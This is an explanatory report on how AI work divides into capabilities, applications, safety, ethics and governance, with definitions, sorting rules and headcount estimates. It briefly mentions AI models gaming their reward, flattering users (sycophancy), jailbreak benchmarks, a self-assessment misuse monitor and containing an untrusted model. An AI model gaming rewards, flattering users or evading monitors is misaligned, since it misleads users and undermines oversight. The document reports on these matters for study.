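# How the AI workforce divides between capabilities, applications, safety and ethics

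## The three kinds of AI work and how they became separate

Researchers and engineers in artificial intelligence (AI) do three broad kinds of work. Some make the most advanced models more capable, some build products on existing models, and some study the harms that AI causes or might cause and try to reduce them. People in the last group work on safety, ethics or governance, which have separate histories and largely separate staff. All three kinds of work grew out of one academic field and mostly separated after 2012.

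Anyone who funds, staffs or regulates AI work has to ask how large each part is, whether it is growing or shrinking, and what can keep attention on ethical questions while companies compete over stronger models and new products. The answers depend a good deal on how the parts are defined, so it helps to define them before looking at any figures.

### What the terms mean

| Kind of work | Definition | An ordinary job |
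|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Work meant to make AI models able to do more, or do it better or more cheaply | An engineer runs training experiments to find the mix of data that makes the next model better at writing code |
| Application building | Work that turns existing models into products, services or internal tools | A programmer at an insurer connects a bought-in model to the claims system so that it drafts replies to customers |
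| Safety research | Technical work to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended or malicious harm | A researcher checks whether a model behaves worse when nothing suggests a test is under way |
| Ethics research | Work on fairness, accountability, privacy, labour and other effects of AI on people and society | A social scientist compares how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects women and men |
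| Governance work | Policy, legal and advocacy work on how people develop and use AI | A civil servant drafts a rule that makes companies report serious AI accidents |

The purpose of the work determines its category. Employer and technique are poor guides, because one large company may employ people in all five categories, and an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests uses much the same methods as a colleague who trains it to write better code.

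"Safety" is the least settled of these terms. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from a Georgetown University policy centre, used it to mean mainly technical research on unintended behaviour, which excludes legal, political and social research. They also conceded that the term is a "fuzzy catch-all". Their brief covered three branches. Robustness research studies systems that work well in general but fail in particular circumstances, for example when someone slightly alters a photograph to fool an image classifier. Interpretability research tries to turn the millions or billions of numbers inside a model into something a person can understand. Reward learning lets a model learn what its objective should be when a fixed score would only approximate what people want. The definition in the table is somewhat wider because it also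 includes malicious misuse.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a much wider definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems as AI safety. Under that definition, the social scientist with the hiring tool does safety research too. They find the idea simple and appealing, but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations talk. The narrow definition has a practical advantage for counting, because listing safety and ethics staff separately prevents growth in safety staff from hiding a decline in ethics staff.

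A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two people who each give half their week to safety make one FTE. The unit matters most in universities, where a professor may be listed as a safety researcher because of one doctoral student and one paper a year on safety. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run models, and research teams inside a company compete for it much as they compete for posts. A frontier company trains the most capable general-purpose models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. Most other businesses with AI staff rent or download a model and build on it.

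### From one academic field to several occupations

Universities did much of the early work on neural networks, the mathematical models behind today's AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, founded a company around deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Their system recognised objects in images far better than earlier ones. Google bought the company, and the university announced the sale on 12 March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*. Both students moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between Google and his university research, according to the university's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*.

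Facebook, now Meta, opened its own research laboratory late the same year. Meta (2023), in an anniversary post, recalls that Mark Zuckerberg went to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to persuade researchers to join. Many other academics later made the same move. Universities could have kept competing for a while longer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, a handful of graphics chips was enough to train a language model, but OpenAI, rather than a university, produced GPT in 2018.

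The early safety groups were well outside this hiring market. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 survey by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, announced the first grant programme dedicated to AI safety, which gave about $7 million to 37 research teams. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy recommended contributing $1,186,000.

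The winning projects covered a wider range of topics than people now associate with a safety programme. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) mentions projects on aligning superintelligent systems with human values, on AI systems that explain their decisions, on the economic effects of AI, and on human control of weapons. Some of these topics now belong mostly to ethics and governance.

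The field narrowed and became more technical soon afterwards. In August 2016, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), Open Philanthropy awarded the University of California, Berkeley about $5.6 million over five years to launch the centre under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One of Open Philanthropy's (2016) reasons was that an academic centre would help establish safety research as a field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published the same year, set out five tasks: limiting harmful side effects, stopping systems from gaming their reward, supervising systems whose work takes a lot of effort to check, letting systems explore without doing damage, and keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions. A company could hire an engineer to work on any of these tasks, which would have been hard to do for the philosophical worry they came from.

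Ethics research took shape in the same years, through workshops. The ACM FAccT conference, now the main venue for work on fairness and accountability, first met at New York University's law school in February 2018 under the name FAT*. It built on a machine-learning workshop that had run for over four years, and it brought in lawyers and social scientists alongside computer scientists. The AIES conference, on AI, ethics and society, also began that year. DeepMind announced its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017, and other companies set up ethics teams around the same time. Companies later closed some of these teams.

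After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, application building changed from a specialism into a common job. Programmers with no training in machine learning could now build and sell products that relied on somebody else's model. The release also brought research closer to products at the largest companies. Alphabet merged its two advanced laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. Meta created a generative AI product group that year, and Fortune (2024) reported that it combined its research laboratory with that group in January 2024. A researcher in such a unit may do both capabilities research and application building.

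Governments were the last employers to enter AI safety. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Safety researchers who wanted to test powerful models could now do so as public employees.

### Why safety and ethics became two communities

The safety and ethics communities both think that too little effort goes into preventing harm from AI, but they reached that view by different routes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the chance that machines far more capable than people would end human life. It traces ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) adds that ethics research gained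 momentum once AI systems in use had begun to do visible, documented harm.

The two backgrounds lead to different diagnoses of the same failure. Suppose a system wrongly refuses welfare benefits to thousands of people. A safety researcher will tend to look for a fault in the objective, such that what the designers specified was not quite what they wanted. An ethics researcher will tend to ask who chose the objective, whose records went into the training data, and whether the people refused benefits can appeal. These questions may lead the ethics researcher to conclude that no such system should exist. That conclusion falls within the stated scope of ACM FAccT, which includes whether anyone should hand such decisions to computing systems at all.

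Funding then reinforced the division. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, and Holden Karnofsky explained why in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. He estimated at least a 10% chance that, within 20 years, AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but would be so harmful that even a small probability justified a large effort. He ranked job losses and inequality lower because they would probably develop gradually and leave time to respond, the damage would be less extreme, and other people were already somewhat more active on them. He added that this ranking could easily change.

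The ranking is hard to fault if one accepts the method, but people dispute the method, particularly whether a small chance of an enormous future loss should outweigh harm that is already happening to identifiable people. Roytburg and Miller describe the ethics side's complaint as a "distraction argument" that attention and funds go to speculative dangers while justice for people whom AI harms today has to wait. Some engineers complain in turn that people who call for "justice" or "inclusivity" seldom say what to change in a model.

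Ethics research had different donors. On 10 January 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) presented it as a way to bring the humanities and social sciences into AI development. The fund's early grants, listed in the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, supported work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, and groups such as AI Now and Data & Society that study bias and the human labour behind automated systems. By contrast, a later survey of safety donors, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, describes their giving as "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues".

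People also entered the two fields in different ways. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical path into safety: a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about doing the most good, and takes a job at a company that builds large language models. The ideas behind this path come largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. Career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold the community together as much as papers do. Ethics researchers had their own peer-reviewed conferences, FAccT and AIES, but safety researchers had none and published much of their work as preprints and blog posts.

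Critics of the safety community emphasize these origins. *Whose Safety?* (2026) follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in connecting the field's founding ideas to the eugenics tradition, and argues that people who hold those ideas do not regard anti-Black discrimination as catastrophic enough to address. This goes too far as an account of the whole field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, a concern much closer to reliability engineering than to human extinction. But their review left out the online forums, where the writers these critics have in mind do much of their arguing.

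The safety and ethics communities have become largely separate. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of co-author links stayed within one field. Only 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields, so contact between them depends on few people. Individual researchers are less divided than the 83% figure suggests, since about half of those with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

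Safety and ethics papers also rarely engage with each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far each one discussed the other field's positions and combined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. This is partly ordinary specialisation, since a paper on the inner circuits of a network has little reason to discuss hiring law. Among the few papers that did engage, ethics authors were over four times as likely as safety authors to reject the other side's framing outright. The two fields engaged with each other most often on whose values a model should follow, and hardly ever on technical robustness.

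Some researchers are trying to close the gap, and since the mid-2020s they have had a joint body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from technical, social, policy and philosophical backgrounds, recruited mainly through the association's 2026 conference. The technical researchers placed less value on studies with human participants than the others did, and worked across disciplines less often. Most respondents had chosen to attend a joint event, so the gap is probably larger in the wider field.

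## Deciding which work counts as safety

Any figure for safety staff, papers or spending depends on which work counts as safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 are about better ways to train models on human feedback, which makes chatbots both less offensive and more useful to customers. The number of safety papers could reasonably be put at 80 or 49, depending on whether such training is classed as safety or product work.

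### Four sorting rules

The five definitions given earlier sort work by what the researcher is trying to do. This is the easiest rule to use in a survey or on a staff list, and it covers projects that have produced nothing yet. But outsiders cannot observe a project's purpose, and many projects have more than one. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully may want both to prevent accidents and to ship a better product.

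Sorting papers by topic avoids guessing at researchers' motives. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, counts a paper as safety research if its main subject is getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, with "minimal adverse side effects", under real-world conditions. Robustness, explainability, bias, monitoring and the alignment of systems with human values all qualify. Most public policy research and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning do not. Within ethics research, a paper on how to build a particular idea of fairness into a system usually qualifies, but a paper on what fairness ought to mean usually does not.

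ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand, then wrote simple tests, mostly based on keywords, to label many more. They kept a test only if it was right about at least 74% of the articles it picked out. They used the resulting labels to train a classifier, which they ran on every English-language AI article in ETO's database. A count like this can therefore be wrong because of how safety is defined or because the classifier mislabels articles. ETO describes its definition as "broad by design" and asks readers to treat the figures as estimates.

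Sorting by effect means asking what the work does to models. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. If a new model scores higher than its predecessor on a safety test but is no more capable, that is a clear safety gain. If it is also more capable, the overall result is uncertain, because a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika call an increase in capability that results from safety work an externality, or more plainly, a capability side effect.

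They recommend measuring how much each new method improves both the safety score and ordinary performance, such as accuracy at recognising images. Their example is anomaly detection, which warns operators when a system encounters something unfamiliar. More accurate image models tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

The effect rule is appealing in principle but hard to use for a headcount. Researchers often cannot predict which of their findings will later help someone train a stronger model, and policy work has no benchmark. Hendrycks and Mazeika also describe a safety-capabilities ratio, which can rank projects oddly if taken literally. A tiny safety gain that adds nothing to capabilities has an infinite ratio, so it would rank above a large safety gain that adds slightly to capabilities.

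*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal to slow AI development, has the strictest rule. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and any compute with "any positive capabilities effects" would count as capabilities, even if the same work makes models safer. That includes experiments to improve algorithms, preparing training data and training stronger models. Classifiers that check for misuse have a separate category. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot put work with large capability side effects in another category.

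A company that has agreed to limit its capabilities research has a reason to relabel some of it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore rather classify harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress. They point out that the most robust definition would treat everything an AI company does as capabilities. They don't adopt it, partly because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety.

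The side effects of safety work also matter when fixing its share in advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The company lost little by committing to one of the fixed shares tested before anyone knew how well the safety technology would work, unless the safety work also advanced capability.

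### The same eight jobs under each rule

A team at a hypothetical company has eight people, each with one full-time job. The interpretability researcher looks for hidden faults in the model, and the findings occasionally help colleagues train a better one. The security engineer guards the model against theft so that criminals cannot run a copy without safeguards. The content moderator removes abusive posts that people write on the company's forum.

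| Job | By intention | By topic | By effect | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model on human feedback | Safety | Safety | Other | Other |
| Interpretability | Safety | Safety | Safety | Other |
| Misuse classifiers | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Content moderation | Other | Other | Other | Other |
| Fairness audits | Other | Safety | Safety | Other |
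| Policy | Other | Other | Safety | Other |
| Security | Safety | Other | Safety | Safety |
| **Safety share** | **5 of 8 (63%)** | **5 of 8 (63%)** | **6 of 8 (75%)** | **3 of 8 (38%)** |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. Human feedback fails the effect rule because Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences for everyday tasks tends to make a model more capable in general. Policy passes because Hendrycks and Mazeika include regulation among the indirect influences on safety, and a policy specialist does not make the model more capable. Security fails the topic rule because ETO's list includes malicious inputs to a model but not theft of the model itself.

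Dean and Larsen's rule only separates capabilities from everything else, so calculating a safety share requires a further test. The last column therefore counts a job as safety only if it passes the intention rule and has no capability side effect. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) equate safety research with "non-capabilities R&D". Extending this definition to every job on the team would count six people as safety workers, including the content moderator, instead of three.

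The intention and topic rules give the same share but include different people. The security engineer counts as a safety worker by intention but not by topic, and the reverse is true of the fairness auditor. If the company replaced its fairness auditor with a second security engineer, its safety share would rise to 75% by intention and fall to 50% by topic.

Small changes in the facts can affect the count as much as the choice of rule. If the training team started training the model on the dangerous-capability tests, the strict share would fall to two of eight. Publication can also have side effects. A commenter on the forum post *Request: Stop Advancing AI Capabilities* suggested that work by ARC Evals, a group that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, may have inspired the creators of AutoGPT, an early program for running GPT-4 as an agent. The commenter thought this made a few weeks'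 difference at most, since others were building similar tools. This is only a guess, but under a rule that counts any positive effect, a difference of a few weeks would be enough to reclassify the work.

Measuring compute instead of people would widen the gap between the rules. If training on human feedback uses 80% of the team's compute, safety's share is at least 80% when work is sorted by intention and at most 20% under the strict rule.

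Each rule suits a different purpose. The strict rule makes sense for a legal limit on capabilities research, where companies will look for loopholes, but it would undercount people who work to prevent harm. The intention rule is more practical for a staff survey. A topic list works best for large collections of papers, because nobody can interview everyone who wrote several hundred thousand articles. The effect rule is most useful to a funder choosing between individual projects, who can ask each applicant for both measurements.

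### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The effect rule works only if safety scores measure something other than general ability, and in 2024 many did not. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models did better on common safety benchmarks simply by being more capable. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they calculated the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score:

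capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Here *B* is the table of scaled scores, with one row per model and one column per test, and PC₁ is the list of weights. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they have no consistent relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated values below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the general-ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

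| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising very capable AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Discrimination in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
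| Resisting human-written tricks to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked general capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The negative results were for problems that grew as models improved. More capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

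Whether work counted as safety sometimes depended on a technical choice, such as how to measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 with language models' accuracy because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Another measure, which does not reward accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

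Bias tests generally had fairly low correlations with capability, which matters for counts that include ethics research. The main exception, with a correlation of 0.77, was the part of the BBQ bias test in which the questions contain enough information to answer them. BBQ's designers had included these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and other developers still cited performance on them as a safety result.

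The study's results on particular benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, because its models were from 2024 or earlier and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues thought that one older test of resistance to misleading text had probably measured something distinct in earlier models, before scores on it began to track general performance. They also left out interpretability, which had no established benchmark, although it was the second-largest topic among the company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected.

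Using these correlations to sort researchers would also be a mistake. A high correlation means that more capable models do better on the safety test, but it doesn't establish that work on the problem has the side effect of making models more capable. A researcher can still use the Brier score to compare two calibration methods on the same model. The high correlations are a better argument against companies comparing a new model with an older, weaker one and presenting the improvement as progress on safety.

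### Can safety and capabilities work be separated?

Some researchers reject separating safety from capabilities research. The forum post *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* sets out the view that alignment researchers need to understand how artificial general intelligence works, and so depend on progress in capabilities. A more practical argument is that fixing faults users notice, such as invented facts and misread instructions, makes a model both safer and a better product, so a rule against advancing capabilities as a side effect would discourage safety researchers from fixing them.

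Recent work on misuse supports part of this case. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation for signs of harm straight after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Because the same model writes the responses and assesses the conversations, the assessments improve as the models improve. People outside a frontier company would struggle to develop such a tool.

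But in this example, a stronger model makes a better monitor, while nothing in the method makes the model stronger. Safety researchers clearly need access to the best models, but that does not make training those models safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly reply that capabilities research already attracts plenty of effort, so safety researchers can leave it to others and use the results once they are available. They also see many neglected safety problems that need no further advance in capabilities. Their reply is weaker for problems that appear only while a new model is being trained, because outsiders cannot study these until the company has finished.

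The opposing worry is that a blurred boundary lets companies relabel product work. Ren and colleagues describe three ways this happens. Researchers tend to accept a paper as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. Companies under public or regulatory pressure report whichever safety scores rise with capability. Grant applicants describe ordinary capabilities projects as safety projects because the grant-maker funds safety. None of these requires lying, and the first can be unintentional.

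The papers that Delaney and colleagues collected are consistent with this worry but do not prove it. Human feedback was the largest topic, and no papers covered risks from interactions between AI systems or how to contain a model that its developer does not trust. Delaney and colleagues expected some of the neglected topics to stay neglected without outside funding, because companies had little commercial reason to take them up. However, companies do not publish all their safety research. The researchers who first developed training on human feedback did so as a safety technique, and its later commercial success is little evidence of their motives.

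Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. That seems right for human feedback, but much less so for misuse classifiers or fairness audits. Anyone counting safety jobs can handle the overlap by listing mixed work separately. The imaginary team, with its jobs sorted by intention, would then have three safety jobs, two mixed jobs (human feedback and interpretability) and three others. Readers who disagree about the mixed jobs could count them as safety or leave them out.

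### What a count has to state

Companies seldom publish enough detail for anyone to do this. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that European regulators face the same difficulty: since August 2026 they have been able to demand documents from AI companies and run their own tests, but each company still partly decides what "safe" means. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. A headcount or budget figure needs something similar, though shorter. To be comparable with another count, it should state:

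- the sorting rule, and where it puts human feedback, interpretability, content moderation and security, since these jobs move most easily between categories;
- the unit, such as people, FTEs, papers, money or compute;
- the total that the share refers to, for example all employees or only research staff;
- who did the sorting, and the error rate if they used software;
- how it treats work that improves both safety and capabilities;
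- the date, and any change in the rule since the previous count.

A hypothetical company might report that it had 400 full-time-equivalent research staff on 1 November 2026. Of these, 30 described their main work as safety, and another 25, listed separately, worked on human feedback. Its safety share would be 7.5%. If the company moved those 25 into the safety category a year later without disclosing the change, the share would rise to almost 14%, although nobody had changed jobs.

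## Counting capabilities researchers and application builders

No register lists the world's capabilities researchers or application builders, so estimates have to rely on company headcounts, job advertisements, online professional profiles or conference author lists. None of these sorts people by the purpose of their work, so each is only a proxy for the number of people in either group.

| Method | What it counts | What it misses |
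|---|---|---|
| Company headcounts | Everyone on the payroll | Contractors, and usually the split between research, engineering, product and sales |
| Job advertisements | Posts a company wants to fill, often by department | The staff it already has, and how many people each advertisement brings in |
| Professional profiles | People who name an employer and describe their skills online | People with thin or outdated profiles, and countries where few workers use the network |
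| Conference author lists | People who published at a particular conference | Researchers whose employers keep their work private, and engineers who don't write papers |

### Headcounts at frontier companies

Anthropic's growth is the best documented, because the company had to disclose its size before selling shares to the public. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to figures from its registration filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The best figures for 2023 come from The Information, a technology news outlet that counted staff at several AI companies. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of consultancies that uses Anthropic as a comparison case, puts its staff at 2,000 in 2025.

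The figures for OpenAI are sparser. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report from March that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to grow to about 8,000 by the end of the year.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | – | about 940 |
| Mid-2025 | – | about 2,000 |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | – |
| 30 September 2026 | – | about 5,300 |
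| End of 2026 | about 8,000 (reported plan) | – |

Google DeepMind is missing from the table because Alphabet reports headcount for the whole group, not for each laboratory. The 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain would also cause a jump in any headcount series that spanned it, even with no new hires.

Outside estimates of a company's headcount can differ widely. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, from a firm that sells workforce data, gives 617 employees for 2023 and 4,747 for June 2026. TrueUp, a job-search site, listed 4,000 in mid-2026. Revelio's 2026 figure fits the filing well, but its 2023 figure is about twice what The Information reported for the end of that year, perhaps because some people name a company on their profiles without being on its payroll. Anthropic grew almost eightfold between 2023 and June 2026 if it started with 617 employees, and almost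 sixteenfold if it started with 300.

Agreement between two figures is also weaker evidence when both come from the same source. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives a monthly average cost per employee that implies a workforce of about 5,300. But Kabir also worked from Anthropic's filing, and probably divided the quarter's bill by the headcount in it.

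OpenAI's reported plan to employ 8,000 people by the end of 2026 is hard to check from outside. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* (2026). OpenAI would need to add about 3,500 people in a little over nine months, or roughly 375 a month after replacing anyone who left. It had added about 130 a month on average since late 2023, and Anthropic added about 210 a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so the plan is ambitious even for this industry. On 21 August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks job boards, showed 749 open roles. If each brought in one person, they would cover two months of the necessary hiring, which fits the plan but also fits much slower growth.

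Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI was also recruiting for what the report called "technical ambassadorship", which means helping businesses make better use of its tools. Neither version of the story breaks down the 3,500 posts by function, so the number of capabilities researchers would be unknown even if the total of 8,000 were confirmed.

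Headcounts have also become a poorer measure of how much work a company does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study the company published about itself, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Code per person and sales per representative both rose. An agent hour is not equivalent to an employee hour, though, and people had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic had meanwhile shifted its hiring away from junior technical posts. Such a company could expand its capabilities research considerably with little change in the number of researchers.

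### What job advertisements add

Job advertisements are the main public evidence on how frontier AI companies divide their hiring. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that sales and related "go-to-market" roles had become the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Over one year, these roles grew from 18% to 28% of openings at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic.

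Anthropic appears to have advertised more jobs outside go-to-market roles in 2026 than in 2025, even though their share of its postings fell, so the lower share does not by itself indicate a retreat from research. Revelio Labs counted 954 active job postings at the company in 2026, 94.9% more than a year earlier, which implies about 490 in 2025. Epoch AI's percentages can be applied to those totals only roughly, because the two sets of figures may not cover the same months. Go-to-market postings would have risen from about 83 to 296. All other postings would have grown by around 60%, from about 406 to 658, while their share fell from 83% to 69%.

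A second difficulty is that category names don't always show what kind of work people do. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay's newsletter analysis of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, includes solutions architects and forward deployed engineers in its sales group. They are application builders under the definitions used here, because they are technical staff who fit a model to a particular customer's systems. A salesperson who never works with the software belongs to none of the five kinds of work. Lindsay's research group combines interpretability and alignment with research that makes models more capable.

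Software engineers are even harder to place. Of the 406 Anthropic openings that TrueUp listed, 148 (36%) were in software engineering, 49 (12%) in sales and 26 (6%) in research. Some of those engineers would build customer products, and others would maintain the computers used to train the next model. OpenAI's listings on FirstIn include a software engineer for "Collective Communication", the exchange of data between chips during large computations, and a research engineer in a team called Applied Engineering. The first job is probably capabilities work despite its ordinary title, and the second may well be application building. The capabilities share of Anthropic's openings could be anywhere from 6% to 43%, depending on whether one counts none or all of the software engineers, and removing safety researchers would lower both figures.

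Job advertisements are also a weak guide to hiring. Epoch AI points out that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that one listing for a research engineer might produce ten hires or none. The oldest OpenAI listing on FirstIn, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that a role left open for months usually means high standards, poor pay or a lack of willing candidates, but a company may equally have kept a listing up for three years and hired many people through it.

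Job advertisements are therefore most useful for tracking one company over time using the same categories. They are much less useful for estimating how many researchers it employs, because a company can have a large research department with few vacancies. The advertisements don't support, for example, the figure of about 320 researchers that comes from multiplying TrueUp's 6% by Anthropic's 5,300 staff.

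### Authors at a leading conference

Conference papers cover universities and smaller companies as well as frontier companies, and they name the people who did the work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, studies researchers who published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It continues a series by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. The 5,823 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting had 25,677 authors. The Carnegie team used AI tools to trace the careers of more than 10,000 of them, about 40%. The previous edition used a much smaller random sample. The team defines a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree.

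| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin authors in the US for each US-origin author in China | 46 | 30 |
| Top-ranked institution | Google | Peking University |

China overtook the United States as a place of work partly because it trained more of the authors and partly because more of them stayed. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the rise in those staying to a booming job market in China and tighter American visa rules. The United States still depends heavily on people from abroad. Only 13% of authors took their first degree there, and 89% of those stayed to work, so they make up about a third of the authors now working in the country. South Korea kept 77% of its graduates and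 Europe 60%.

The study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These appear to be counts within the sample of slightly more than 10,000 people, because the American share is 21 percentage points higher by workplace than by origin, and 21% of the sample is close to 2,145. If the rest of the authors resemble the sample, the American net gain across the whole conference would be around 5,400.

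The Carnegie Endowment regards NeurIPS authors as the people most likely to push the technology forward. That is reasonable for academic research, but less so for frontier companies, which have commercial reasons to keep their best methods private. Google could have lost first place because it published less or because a university published more, and the author list does not show which. The list also includes doctoral students who contributed to a single paper, and NeurIPS accepts work on safety and fairness as well as capabilities. The country shares are therefore good evidence about who does publishable machine-learning research, but weaker evidence about who builds the strongest models.

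The 2025 figures should be more precise than the earlier ones because the new method uses a larger sample, which reduces random error. The method may also introduce new errors if the AI tools misread career records from some countries more often than from others. The 14-point shift in China's share is too large for sampling error alone to explain, but the two-point fall in India's share is less certain.

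### Researchers inside consultancies

Many people with research skills work at firms that publish little and train no large models. With funding from Coefficient Giving, Schons and colleagues looked for them in companies that offer machine-learning consulting, because they hoped these people could take on safety projects. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which employed about 3.27 million people. Their central estimate was that 1,121 of those employees, or about one in 2,900, were technical machine-learning researchers, with an 80% confidence interval from 252 to 3,165.

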